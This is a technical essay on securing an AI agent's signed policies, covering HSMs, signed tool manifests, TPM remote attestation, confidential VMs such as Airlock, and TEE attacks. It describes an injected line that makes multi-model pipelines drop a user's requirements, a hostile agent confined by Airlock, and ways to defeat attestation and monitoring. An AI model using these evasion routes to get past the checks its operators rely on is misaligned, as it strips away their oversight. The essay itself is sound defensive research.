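Nobody could establish what the HSMs had signed. The HSMs lost their own logs when switched off, and DigiNotar hadn't followed the vendor's advice to copy the logs to a separate server. The CA software kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered records there. The investigators found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. They also found suspicious dates on the library files one server used to communicate with the HSM. The files were identical to the manufacturer's originals, but the intruder could have altered them and later restored the originals. The investigators did not pursue the possibility that the intruder had sent requests directly to the HSM, bypassing the CA software.

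The intruder at DigiNotar, a certificate authority (CA), didn't need a copy of any key to issue rogue certificates. The last known rogue certificate dates from 20 July and the last trace of the intruder from 24 July. In August, an attacker used a single rogue certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The CA software may have been able to produce rogue certificates nearly identical to older genuine ones, so even certificates that seemed to predate the break-in were no longer trustworthy. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, and a court declared the company bankrupt in September.

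As far as anyone knows, DigiNotar's HSMs kept its keys from being stolen, but this did little for the company because it couldn't tell which signatures it had authorized. An operator who keeps a complete record of signatures on another machine has a better chance of continuing to use the key after a break-in.

### Narrowing what a device will sign

Once a smartcard had authorised the use of a key at DigiNotar, the HSM signed whatever the software sent. A stricter device requires approval for each signature. This is impractical for revocation lists, which a CA has to sign regularly, but the CA can sign them with a separate key if the software that reads them allows it. An agent's operator could similarly use one key to sign policies and another to sign routine records.

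An HSM can also require several people to approve, often at a supervised key ceremony. Suppose that any *k* of *n* people can approve a signature, and that an attacker has an independent chance *p* of obtaining each person's approval. The chance of obtaining enough approvals is

P = Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. With three approvals out of six and *p* = 0.1, this comes to about 1.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one person acting alone. The owner can also lose up to three of the six cards and still sign. The calculation is worthless if one trick can deceive everybody at once.

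Rate limits help when the attacker needs many signatures. DigiNotar's intruder had 124 certificates signed on 18 July and another 124 two days later, and a limit inside the HSM might have stopped most of them or at least raised an alarm. But the interception in Iran used one certificate, which a limit would probably have let through. One bad signature is also enough to compromise an agent's policy, so a rate limit there is mainly useful as an alarm.

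A signing policy inside the device can block signatures on particular contents, such as a certificate for google.com or an agent policy that allows every network address. The device must receive the whole document, because a hash doesn't show what the document permits. Sambrook puts such checks in the server instead. The server limits the scope and number of requests and compares each proposed action with what the user intended. The poster reports no tests. An attacker with root on that server could presumably skip the checks and send requests directly to the keystore, so root access to the agent's machine must not also give root access to the server.

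### Bybit, 2025

Human approval works only if people can see what they are approving. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

The money was in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. A program on the blockchain controlled the wallet and required at least three people to sign each transaction, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The signers reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and signed them with hardware devices.

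Bybit announced that its forensic review had traced the attack to a Safe developer's compromised credentials, which gave the attackers access to Safe's systems. The investigators' report, as quoted in The Daily Hodl (2025), concludes that someone apparently replaced a script on Safe's website on 19 February. (heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, which draws on findings from Safe and the security firm Mandiant, gives 17 February.) The new script targeted Bybit's wallet and waited for its next transaction. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* adds that the signers' browsers loaded this script from Safe's cloud storage, and that the investigators at Sygnia had at that point found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure.

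On 21 February, the website displayed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction that the devices signed gave the attackers control of the wallet's program. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports valid signatures from three of the six signers. The attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks without needing to steal a private key.

Requiring three signatures gave little protection because all the signers relied on the same website. In the calculation above, a 10 per cent chance of altering a page that every signer trusts raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 1.6 to about 11 per cent.

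A trusted display is meant to prevent this. The device that holds the key has its own screen and generates the text on it from the data it is about to sign, so an altered website can't change that text. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, an analyst named Fierman says that Bybit's signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device. This criticism may be a little harsh, since small devices often show a complicated transaction as a string of digits that few people could interpret. A useful display for an agent's policy would list the changes in plain words, such as that the agent could now reach any network address instead of three.

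The fatal request also changed the wallet's rules, so a limit on payment size would not necessarily have caught it. The equivalent for an agent is a request to replace the trust anchor. Operators should require more approvals for that than for an ordinary policy, and the approvers should check it on separate equipment.

### What a device can do for a public anchor

A device can protect a public trust anchor from change, although making the anchor non-exportable achieves nothing. A TPM, for example, has a small permanent memory where the operator can store the anchor's hash and lock it against further writing. The operator also has to prevent deletion, because someone with the TPM's owner password, which is empty on many machines, may be able to delete the entry and create another in its place.

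Root can still make the checking program ignore the locked entry, so the operator may prefer to have the device run the check itself, using an anchor that root can't alter. If the device signs its answer, a program on another machine can rely on it, but root can still make the launcher on the host ignore the answer.

As with a separate computer, the device has more influence if it holds something the agent needs. Suppose it stores the private key with which the agent logs in to a code repository, and it uses the key only after it has verified a policy. Root can submit the genuine policy to unlock the key and then start the agent under a forged one. The device has established that a valid policy exists, which doesn't mean that the agent is running under it. (A TPM can restrict a key to a machine that has loaded particular software, but this depends on the measurements used in remote attestation.)

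To close the gap, the device has to check each request against the policy, for example by signing a log-in only if the repository is on the policy's list. The device then enforces the policy for that credential, but root can still misuse the repositories on the list.

### An old policy with a valid signature

Numbering the policies stops an attacker from replaying an old one only if the record of the highest number seen is protected. A hardware counter can hold that record safely because its value survives a restart and can only go up.

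Suppose a separate computer acts as a gateway that controls the agent's only route to the network, and a device attached to it holds the operator's public key *pk* and a counter *c*. Each policy *P* has a version number *v*, and the operator signs the two together, so that *s* = Sign(*sk*, (*v*, *P*)). The device accepts the policy only if

Verify(*pk*, (*v*, *P*), *s*) succeeds and *v* ≥ *c*,

and after accepting it, the device sets *c* to *v*. The gateway enforces only policies that the device has accepted. The attacker has root on the agent's machine and has kept version 7, which opened the whole network for a test.

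| Event | *c* before | Signature | *v* ≥ *c* | Result | *c* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sends version 7 | 6 | Valid | Yes | Accepted | 7 |
| Operator sends version 8, which closes the network again | 7 | Valid | Yes | Accepted | 8 |
| Attacker sends the saved version 7 | 8 | Valid | No | Rejected | 8 |
| Attacker relabels version 7 as version 9 | 8 | Invalid | Yes | Rejected | 8 |
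| Gateway restarts and attacker sends version 7 again | 8 | Valid | No | Rejected | 8 |

The device must verify the signature before raising the counter. Otherwise, anyone could send a policy numbered one billion and make the device reject all the genuine ones, which have lower numbers.

The counter can't show that a newer policy exists. If the attacker blocks version 8 on its way to the gateway, *c* stays at 7 and the gateway keeps accepting version 7. The operator can give each policy an expiry date, provided the gateway has a clock the attacker can't set, or have the gateway fetch policies by a route that bypasses the agent's machine.

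TPMs have counters as well, but a counter on the agent's own machine doesn't stop root from changing the program that compares the numbers.

### Signing an agent's tool requests

An operator can sign a policy in advance, but an agent decides its actions as it works. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) propose signing each tool request. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for language models to call outside tools. Their system writes every request into a manifest, a structured record *M* = (*M*ᵤ, *M*ₘ, τ) that contains the task as the user sees it, technical details such as the tool and its permissions, and a timestamp.

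The system puts the fields in a standard form and checks them against a policy. If they pass, an HSM signs the manifest's hash. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs, and a log records the manifest so that later changes can be detected. The model never has access to the signing key.

Jamshidi and colleagues bound the chance of a successful attack on a manifest by

P ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/*T* + 2^(−κ).

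The outer terms, which cover forged signatures and undetected tampering, are negligible for modern algorithms, where λ and κ are typically 128 or more. The middle term covers manifests accepted outside their permitted time. In it, *T* is how long a manifest stays valid and ε is the uncertainty from clock drift and delays. With *T* = 300 seconds, as in one of the paper's examples, and ε = 1 second, the term is about 0.3 per cent. A larger *T* makes the bound smaller but gives an attacker longer to replay a manifest that is still valid, so the verifier should also remember which manifests it has already accepted.

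In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, the system rejected between 98.7 and 99.4 per cent of manipulated requests, and verification took less than 5 milliseconds on average. When the researchers removed only the signatures, the share of invalid manifests that got through rose from 0.8 to 18.7 per cent. When they removed only the timestamp checks, replay detection fell from 99.1 to 22.8 per cent, even though the signatures still worked.

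These figures are weak evidence about real HSMs, because the researchers simulated part of the HSM signing and the published table of settings still has placeholders for the signature algorithm and the number of runs. The analysis assumes that the HSM is sound and that attackers can't reach the private key. It excludes insiders, malicious verification servers and fully compromised systems running the model. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker with root on the machine that verifies manifests, who could run the tool without a manifest.

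### Mistakes made before signing

A genuine signature can also protect the wrong instructions. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one model reads a user's request and passes the requirements to other models, which together produce a decision. Their manifest lists each requirement as an exact quotation from the request and a rule that a program can check. Ordinary code, which the models can't alter, discards any requirement whose quotation isn't in the request, signs the rest, and later checks both the signature and the final decision. If the decision breaks a rule, the system has one chance to correct it before refusing to act.

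The tasks were artificial and covered access rights, payments and suppliers, with answers that a program could score exactly. The researchers counted an outcome as unsafe if the system went ahead with a decision that broke any of the user's original requirements. In one attack, a program changed a requirement as it passed between models. In another, the attacker added a one-line instruction to drop or rewrite a requirement to the user's request before the first model read it.

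| Model | Unsigned, changed in transit | Signed, changed in transit | Signed, no attack | Signed, line added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% unsafe | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% unsafe | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% unsafe | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Signatures stopped every change in transit, as designed, but they also kept the system from completing the task. With Qwen3-8B, the system refused to act in 97.9 per cent of the runs with such changes. A language model checking in place of signatures did much worse, and with gpt-oss-20b it prevented none of the unsafe outcomes.

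Signatures did not stop the added line, because every unsafe outcome in those runs came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it. The test for exact quotations didn't help either, because the attacker's line was now part of the request. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a manifest with the correct requirements, none of the attacks they tried produced an unsafe outcome, so the weak point was how the model interpreted the request.

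The experiments used a single secret key shared by the signing and checking code, without a hardware security module (HSM). Chen, Zhu and colleagues later repeated the signature checks with public-key signatures and got the same result for all 832 stored manifests. An HSM would presumably not have changed the outcome, because it protects the key, and the manifests were already wrong when they were signed. The study didn't cover stolen keys or an attacker who controls the signing code, so it doesn't measure how much an HSM helps against a root-level attacker.

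The researchers then tried a set of automatic checks before signing, such as whether the manifest covers every "must" in the request. On the recorded runs, these checks blocked all the unsafe outcomes from the added line, but they also refused 45.8, 11.1 and 22.2 per cent of harmless requests for the three models. The researchers had based some of the checks on the wording of the attacks, so new attacks would probably get past them more often. Their specification recommends that a person confirm any requirement that authorises an irreversible action before it is signed, but they did not test this step. It would work against an attacker with root only if the person read the requirement on a display the attacker could not control.

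## What can remote attestation prove about a compromised machine?

A hardware security module (HSM) signs a request without information about the software that sent it. Remote attestation supplies some of that information. A security chip on the agent's machine, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps a running record of the software the machine has loaded. The chip signs this record, and a program on another machine accepts or rejects it. Root can change any file on the agent's machine but can't rewrite the chip's record, so attestation can reveal changes that a local check would miss. However, an attacker can also change the machine in ways that the record doesn't show.

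### Who checks and who acts

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides remote attestation among three main roles. The attester produces evidence about its own state. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to grant a request.

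In the running example, the attester is the agent's machine and the verifier is a server that the operator runs elsewhere. The relying party could be a credential broker, a third machine that issues the short-lived passwords the agent needs to log in to a code repository.

The result can reach the broker in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the agent's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to the broker. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work because the machine can show the same result to several services, but an attacker who breaks in later can keep showing it until it expires. The background-check model seems better for an agent because the broker can ask for new evidence before each grant.

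### Measured boot

A measurement is a hash of a piece of software or configuration. In measured boot, each program in the start-up sequence measures the next one before running it and sends the measurement to the TPM. Measured boot lets everything run and leaves the judgement to the verifier, whereas Secure Boot blocks software that lacks an acceptable signature.

The TPM holds measurements in a small set of registers. A program can't write a value of its choice into one of the boot registers. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

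new value = H(old value ∥ measurement)

Here ∥ means joining two strings end to end. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that this update, called an extend, is a one-way hash, so nobody can remove a measurement afterwards. The boot registers reset only when the machine restarts.

On a typical Linux machine, the whole process runs as follows.

1. The machine starts, and the TPM resets its registers.
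2. Fixed start-up code measures the rest of the firmware, which then measures the boot loader.
3. The boot loader measures the kernel and its command line, then starts the kernel.
4. The kernel's integrity measurement architecture (IMA) measures further files as programs open or run them. Its policy determines which files it covers.
5. The remote verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
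6. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip in usable form. This signed statement is called a quote.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with its reference values, the hashes of the software it expects.

The nonce prevents an attacker from sending a quote saved from a time when the machine was healthy.

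Each program has to measure the next one before starting it, because an altered program that measured itself could submit the hash of the original. An altered boot loader can submit a false hash for the kernel, but the firmware has already measured the boot loader, and the boot loader can't undo that measurement. Nothing measures the first code to run, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound.

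A register contains a single hash, which doesn't show what the machine loaded, so the machine also keeps a log with an entry for each measurement. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, explains how the verifier checks the log against the register. An attacker could edit the log, so the verifier recomputes the register from the log entries and rejects the log if the result differs from the value the TPM signed.

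### A changed anchor file

Suppose, for simplicity, that one register *r* covers everything in the running example. It starts at *r*₀, and *m*₁ to *m*₅ are the measurements.

| What the machine measures | Register afterwards |
|---|---|
| Boot loader | *r*₁ = H(*r*₀ ∥ *m*₁) |
| Kernel and command line | *r*₂ = H(*r*₁ ∥ *m*₂) |
| Launcher | *r*₃ = H(*r*₂ ∥ *m*₃) |
| Checking program | *r*₄ = H(*r*₃ ∥ *m*₄) |
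| Anchor file | *r*₅ = H(*r*₄ ∥ *m*₅) |

An attacker with root writes a new key into the anchor file. When the checking program next opens the file, IMA measures it and gets *m*₅′ instead of *m*₅, so the register ends at *r*₅′ = H(*r*₄ ∥ *m*₅′). The TPM signs *r*₅′, and the verifier finds an unknown hash in the log. If the attacker edits the log to show *m*₅, the verifier computes *r*₅, which doesn't match the signed value. The attacker can submit more measurements, but getting back to *r*₅ would require an *x* for which H(*r*₅′ ∥ *x*) = *r*₅, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

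If the attacker instead replaces the checking program, *m*₄ changes, which changes both *r*₄ and *r*₅ even though the anchor file is unchanged. The verifier can use the log to find which entry caused the change.

Restoring the original file doesn't help the attacker either. If they install a forged key, start the agent and then put the operator's key back, a later inspection of the file will find nothing wrong, but the forged key's hash will still be in the register. The attacker can clear the register by restarting the machine, but TPM quotes include a count of restarts, so the verifier can at least notice an unplanned restart.

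This works only for files that the machine measures. A common ready-made IMA policy measures programs when they run and data files when root reads them. If the checking program runs under an ordinary account, IMA won't record that it read the anchor file, and a forged key will leave the register unchanged, so the operator has to add a rule for the anchor. An attacker may also point the genuine checking program at a forged key elsewhere, or start the agent with a launcher script, which IMA may not measure when an interpreter opens it. If no rule covers those files, the quote will show no sign of the attack.

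Keylime also warns that the TPM doesn't check which program sends a measurement. An attacker could therefore add an entry with the genuine anchor's hash after the forged anchor's entry, to make the file look repaired. The verifier should reject a log that contains any unacceptable entry for the anchor, rather than checking only the latest one.

### Enforcing the result somewhere else

An attacker with root can make the agent's machine ignore the verifier's result, as with any check on a separate computer, so another machine has to act on that result. In the running example, the credential broker does this.

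The broker issues a repository password only after the verifier has accepted a recent quote. Birkholz and colleagues make refusal the default, so an attacker who blocks the evidence gets no password. But if the verifier fails, every agent stops. Keylime treats a false rejection as a successful attack because someone could use it to shut down a whole network.

A broker can also release a key that unlocks an encrypted disk, but it can't take that key back. Once the disk is open, an attacker who becomes root can copy its contents. Passwords that expire after a few minutes limit the damage better. A broker that keeps the password and logs in on the agent's behalf, as the proxy in Tracekit Box does, is safer still.

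A TPM can do something similar without a second machine. It can seal a key, which means it releases or uses the key only while its registers hold particular values. An altered kernel produces different values at the next start, so the key stays locked. But the TPM compares only the registers, so an attacker who breaks in without changing them can use the key. Legitimate updates change the registers too, so the operator has to reseal the key each time.

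### Compromise after measurement

A fresh quote proves that the TPM signed the register values recently, but the measurements may be much older. If a machine started three months ago, today's quote contains a three-month-old measurement of its kernel. If an attacker has since used a kernel flaw to alter the running kernel in memory, nothing has measured the change, because the attacker didn't load a new kernel file. The altered kernel can then make IMA record the original hash of the anchor file while giving the checking program a forged key.

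Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can also change immediately after it produces evidence. Frequent checks narrow this gap for changes that IMA measures. If the verifier requests a quote every 5 minutes and the broker issues passwords that last 10 minutes, an attacker who alters a measured file just after one check can get a password just before the next. The attacker then has access for up to 15 minutes after the change. In general, the limit is *T* + *L* for a check every *T* minutes and passwords that last *L* minutes.

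Checking more often doesn't reveal changes that nothing measures. The operator can make such changes harder with lockdown and prompt patching, and can restart the machine regularly. A restart removes changes that exist only in memory, and the new measurements will expose an altered boot loader or kernel on disk. Malware may try to prevent the restart. Birkholz and colleagues describe one answer, a hardware timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results showing that the machine is healthy. Ordinary software can't switch the timer off. After a restart, the attacker can still return through the same flaw if nobody has fixed it.

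### Evidence from a healthy machine

A nonce doesn't stop an attacker from relaying another machine's evidence in real time. Suppose machine A is compromised and machine B runs exactly the approved software. When the verifier sends A a nonce, A forwards it to B. B's TPM signs it together with B's healthy register values, and A presents the resulting quote as its own. The attacker may even own B, since anyone could install the approved software.

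The main remedy is for the verifier to know which attestation key belongs to which machine. A TPM has a built-in identity key, usually with a certificate from its manufacturer, but according to Keylime, this certificate contains no information about the computer the TPM is in. Keylime doesn't verify a machine's identity by default, and its reporting program can't be relied on to give the right name. Operators therefore need to record each machine's key during set-up, when they know which machine it is. Some manufacturers also supply a device certificate that includes the serial number.

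Identifying the TPM isn't enough, because the broker could verify B's evidence and then send B's password over a connection that ends at A. To prevent this, the quote can include a hash of the public key that protects the connection. Only a machine with the matching private key can then read the reply.

The PRA-TLS protocol (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) detects relayed evidence in another way. It is designed for programs that use an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. A separate program on the same machine, the attester daemon, measures the application that calls the enclave and obtains a quote from the TPM. The daemon also has its own enclave. Two enclaves signed by the same developer can derive the same secret key only if they are on the same processor. The daemon's enclave encrypts the nonce with this key, and the application's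 enclave checks the result. The check fails if the evidence came from another machine.

### Wrong reference values

Reference values are also trust anchors, since the verifier accepts them as correct and compares a machine's measurements with them. If an operator records the reference values from the machine after setting it up, any earlier tampering becomes part of the approved state. NemoClaw's content seal has the same weakness. It is better to calculate the hashes on a separate machine, using packages whose signatures the operator has checked.

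Reference values also go out of date. A software update changes the hashes, and the verifier rejects a healthy machine until someone adds the new ones. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected updates caused Keylime to report such failures. In the same experiments, Ruffin and colleagues found five ways to avoid detection by IMA. An operator who gets frequent false alarms may be tempted to loosen the policy, and Keylime's threat model excludes attacks that exploit a badly written policy.

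Operators also need to remove outdated reference values. Revoking a signing key to make Secure Boot reject an old, flawed boot loader could stop many machines from starting, so Keylime recommends having the verifier check the boot loader's hash against a list of current versions. An operator can remove a vulnerable version from that list without affecting anyone else's machines.

The order of measurements also causes a problem. Each register value depends on the previous one, so two machines that load the same files in a different order end up with different values, and Linux doesn't always load kernel modules in the same order. A verifier can handle this by checking each log entry instead of expecting one final value. PRA-TLS, by Sasaki and colleagues, instead assumes a kernel with all its modules built in.

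### Virtual TPMs in the cloud

A virtual machine rented from a cloud provider often has a virtual TPM, a program that behaves like a TPM chip. An agent with root access inside the virtual machine normally can't alter this program, so it still provides evidence against such an agent. But whoever controls the provider's host can alter it.

As a result, according to Keylime's documentation, the user's trusted computing base is effectively the provider's entire infrastructure. A physical server may have a separate controller that loads authenticated firmware, but a rented virtual machine typically has no equivalent that the customer can check. Virtual TPMs also have no certification programme, whereas manufacturers can have physical ones certified against the standard.

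An attacker could run their own virtual TPM and submit quotes from it. Customers can reduce this risk by getting the genuine virtual TPM's public key directly from the provider. Google Cloud, for example, makes the key available over an authenticated web connection. Getting the key this way protects against outsiders and other customers, but not against the provider.

Running the virtual TPM inside a part of the processor that the host can't access reduces reliance on the provider. But virtual machines are easy to copy, and a malicious host might clone one together with its virtual TPM and mix up the messages from the two, so the verifier has to tie each quote to a particular virtual machine. Keylime adds that most providers' current designs still require trust in some of the provider's own components as well as in the processor.

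### How much rests on an intact kernel

PRA-TLS is carefully designed and has a mathematical proof, so it is a good test of how much attestation depends on its assumptions. Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks or proves that none exist within the model. They let the attacker read, block, change and replay messages between the application, the enclave and the daemon. Tamarin proved that the verifier would not accept replayed, altered or relayed evidence.

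The proof assumes that nobody modifies the kernel after it starts. Sasaki and colleagues state this assumption and place attacks on the kernel and the daemon out of scope. The kernel also enforces the SELinux rule that only the daemon may use the TPM.

Suppose an attacker becomes root and uses a flaw to change the running kernel. The registers still hold their good values. The evidence about the application is

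*e* = H(*n* ∥ *a*),

where *n* is the verifier's nonce and *a* is the hash of the genuine application. Neither value is secret from the attacker, who can calculate *e* without running the application. With SELinux out of the way, the attacker can ask the TPM to sign *e* together with the registers. They can also call the daemon's enclave on the same machine to encrypt the nonce, because, as Sasaki and colleagues explain, any application can call an enclave of this kind. The verifier would then receive correct evidence, from the right machine, about an application that isn't running.

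This is consistent with the proof, which covers the messages between the parts and assumes the parts themselves are sound. The proof is valuable because it rules out easier attacks, such as replaying an old quote. But it gives no protection against an attacker who can turn root access into control of the kernel.

Keylime's threat model similarly assumes that the attacker can control the machine's files and memory, but not the kernel or the other components that measure them.

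The extra checks in PRA-TLS also slow connection setup, which took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. That delay wouldn't matter when an agent starts, but it would if the agent had to set up a new connection for every request.

### Excluding the host's kernel

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code shielded from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the code's memory and blocks other software from reading or changing it. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that TEEs are meant for people who run programs on servers they don't control. TEEs change the second premise of the limiting argument, because an attacker with root on the host can no longer reach some of the code and data there.

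Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which usually contains part of one program. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protect a whole virtual machine (called a confidential virtual machine) with its own kernel. In both cases, the processor or its firmware measures the initial contents and signs a report that a remote verifier can check. The host still decides when the protected code runs and can stop it at any time.

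Putting only the checking program and the anchor in an enclave achieves little, because host root can still start the agent under a different policy. Having an HSM check the policy has the same weakness. More generally, as Sasaki and colleagues describe, a malicious application can give a genuine enclave false inputs or call it in the wrong order, and the enclave's attestation will still be valid.

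Putting the agent and the checking program together in one confidential virtual machine keeps host root out, but an agent that becomes guest root can still alter the checking program.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidential virtual machines to defend against an agent that may control the kernel of its own virtual machine and a host that may be helping it. One machine runs the agent and its tools. The other, the Airlock machine, holds the policies, the real credentials, the log and the supervisor from OpenShell, the sandbox software that NemoClaw also uses. Tracekit Box, by contrast, trusts host root completely.

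The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. When it starts, it gives the processor's firmware a policy that identifies the Airlock machine by the hash of its initial state, and the Airlock machine submits a matching policy. The firmware checks both hashes, gives the two machines a region of memory that only they can access, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. Neither machine can change these policies afterwards.

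To open a connection, the agent sends a request through the shared memory. The supervisor checks the request against the network policy, opens the connection itself and replaces the agent's fake credential with the real one. It checks file accesses in a similar way. An agent with full control of its own kernel can send any request, but it has no other route to the network.

The attestation report for the Airlock machine covers its software, the identity of the agent's machine and the restrictions on shared memory. A booking website could use the report to check that a request comes from an agent under a known policy. Attestation is much more useful here because it gives evidence about the enforcement point as well as the agent's software.

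The Airlock machine also protects its log by linking the records with hashes and sending them to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only online service. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the service has stored its record. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine, they can add false records but can't change the stored ones. They may be able to hide the last few seconds of other activity, such as file accesses.

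No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested the functions on an emulator and measured speed on a small development board that lacks the protective hardware. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each:

| Measure | Ordinary OpenShell | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Local work only | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Whole task, with the external log | not measured | 95.0 s |

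The effect on a whole task is small because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. For large data transfers, throughput between the two machines fell by 51 to 70 per cent. Real hardware may give different results. The argument that Airlock is secure is based on an analysis of its design, and the experiments don't test it against an agent trying to break out.

Airlock's guarantees depend on the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including that machine's kernel. The prototype adds about 12,600 lines of code, including some in the firmware that separates the virtual machines and some that reads requests a hostile agent may have written. A flaw in either place could undo the separation. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and don't claim to close every hidden channel between the agent and a cooperating host.

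They also write that "attestation does not prove that an agent is honest". For example, if the policy allows the agent to write to a repository, the agent could add a harmful program there. The measurements would still be correct, the supervisor would have enforced the policy, and the log would be accurate. But the agent would have misused a permission that the operator gave it, and no hash of its software could have shown this in advance.

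### Attacks on the processor's protection

In 2025, three sets of experiments showed that someone with physical access to a machine could cheaply defeat its trusted execution environment (TEE). All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50, for DDR4 memory | Reading and changing SGX memory; hiding a backdoor in an SEV-SNP virtual machine that still passed attestation | Intel and AMD treated it as out of scope |
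| WireTap | Under $1,000, for DDR4 memory | SGX's attestation key | Intel treated it as out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, for the newer DDR5 memory | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys | AMD planned no fix; both companies published advisories |

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that behaved normally while the machine started, then redirected protected memory addresses to places the attacker could access. WireTap and TEE.fail only recorded memory traffic. They worked because the processors' memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. By watching for repeated values while the processor made a signature, the researchers could work out secret numbers in the calculation and then the private key.

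The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix developed TEE.fail, and that it worked even with AMD's recent Ciphertext Hiding protection. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, an attacker needs physical access to the machine and root privileges on it to modify a kernel driver. An agent that has gained root only over the network therefore can't carry out the attack, but a data centre employee might.

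Losing an attestation key is worse than losing one machine's data, because whoever has the key can sign a report about any software, including software that isn't running in a TEE. TEE.fail extracted keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and also ran work on a graphics processor outside its protected mode while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD is entitled to set that limit, but it removes much of the benefit for the many customers who want a TEE because they don't control the building where the server is.

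An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to deceive any verifier that accepts all genuine processors from that manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative, in which the owner keeps specific devices in a secure place and the verifier stores their keys. The verifier then rejects keys from any other server, even genuine ones.

Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against changes to memory. It also lists a flaw that Google found in how AMD processors checked the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Until AMD fixed the flaw in 2025, an attacker with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode. This fits a root-level attacker much better than an attack that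 requires a circuit board in the server room. Unlike for the physical attacks, updates are available for these flaws, and a verifier can refuse evidence from processors without them.

### The verifier's own trust anchors

A remote verifier checks signatures and hashes, so it needs trust anchors too. Birkholz and colleagues place them in a trust anchor store on the verifier, and the relying party has its own store.

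| Where the anchor is | What it is | What an attacker could do by replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | The verifier's public key | Forge results without any evidence |
| Verifier | The chip manufacturer's key, or the keys of particular machines | Submit quotes from a false TPM |
| Verifier | Reference values, or the key of whoever signs them | Get altered software accepted |

The verifier also needs a separate module to read evidence from each type of TEE, because each type has its own format. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) counts 11 such modules in Trustee, an existing open-source verifier. The modules process data that an attacker may have written, and they run with the verifier's full rights, so a flaw in one can compromise the results for every other type of machine.

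In TrustMee, the machine being checked supplies or names the code for reading its evidence. A compromised machine could send code that accepts everything, so the verifier itself hashes the code, checks who signed it and compares the results with a policy. It also runs the code in a sandbox, where the code can't reach the verifier's signing key or interfere with other checks. The verifier must choose the policy without relying on the code's output, because malicious code could falsely report that the evidence came from an Intel processor. In tests with AMD's SEV-SNP, the sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds when the host handled the cryptography.

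The policy can list either the hash of the code or its signer's public key, with the same trade-off as for an agent's policy file. If it lists the key, an attacker can send an old signed version with a known flaw until its signature expires or someone revokes it.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that TrustMee can't detect errors in approved code, or false statements from a manufacturer whose systems an attacker controls. They also assume that nobody has compromised the verifier. If the verifier's anchors are ordinary files, an attacker with root on its machine can replace them, just as they could replace the agent's anchor file. The broker could first require the verifier to attest to its own state, which Birkholz and colleagues suggest for higher security, but the broker would then need reference values for the verifier.

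## What does keeping the anchor offline add, and how does recovery work?

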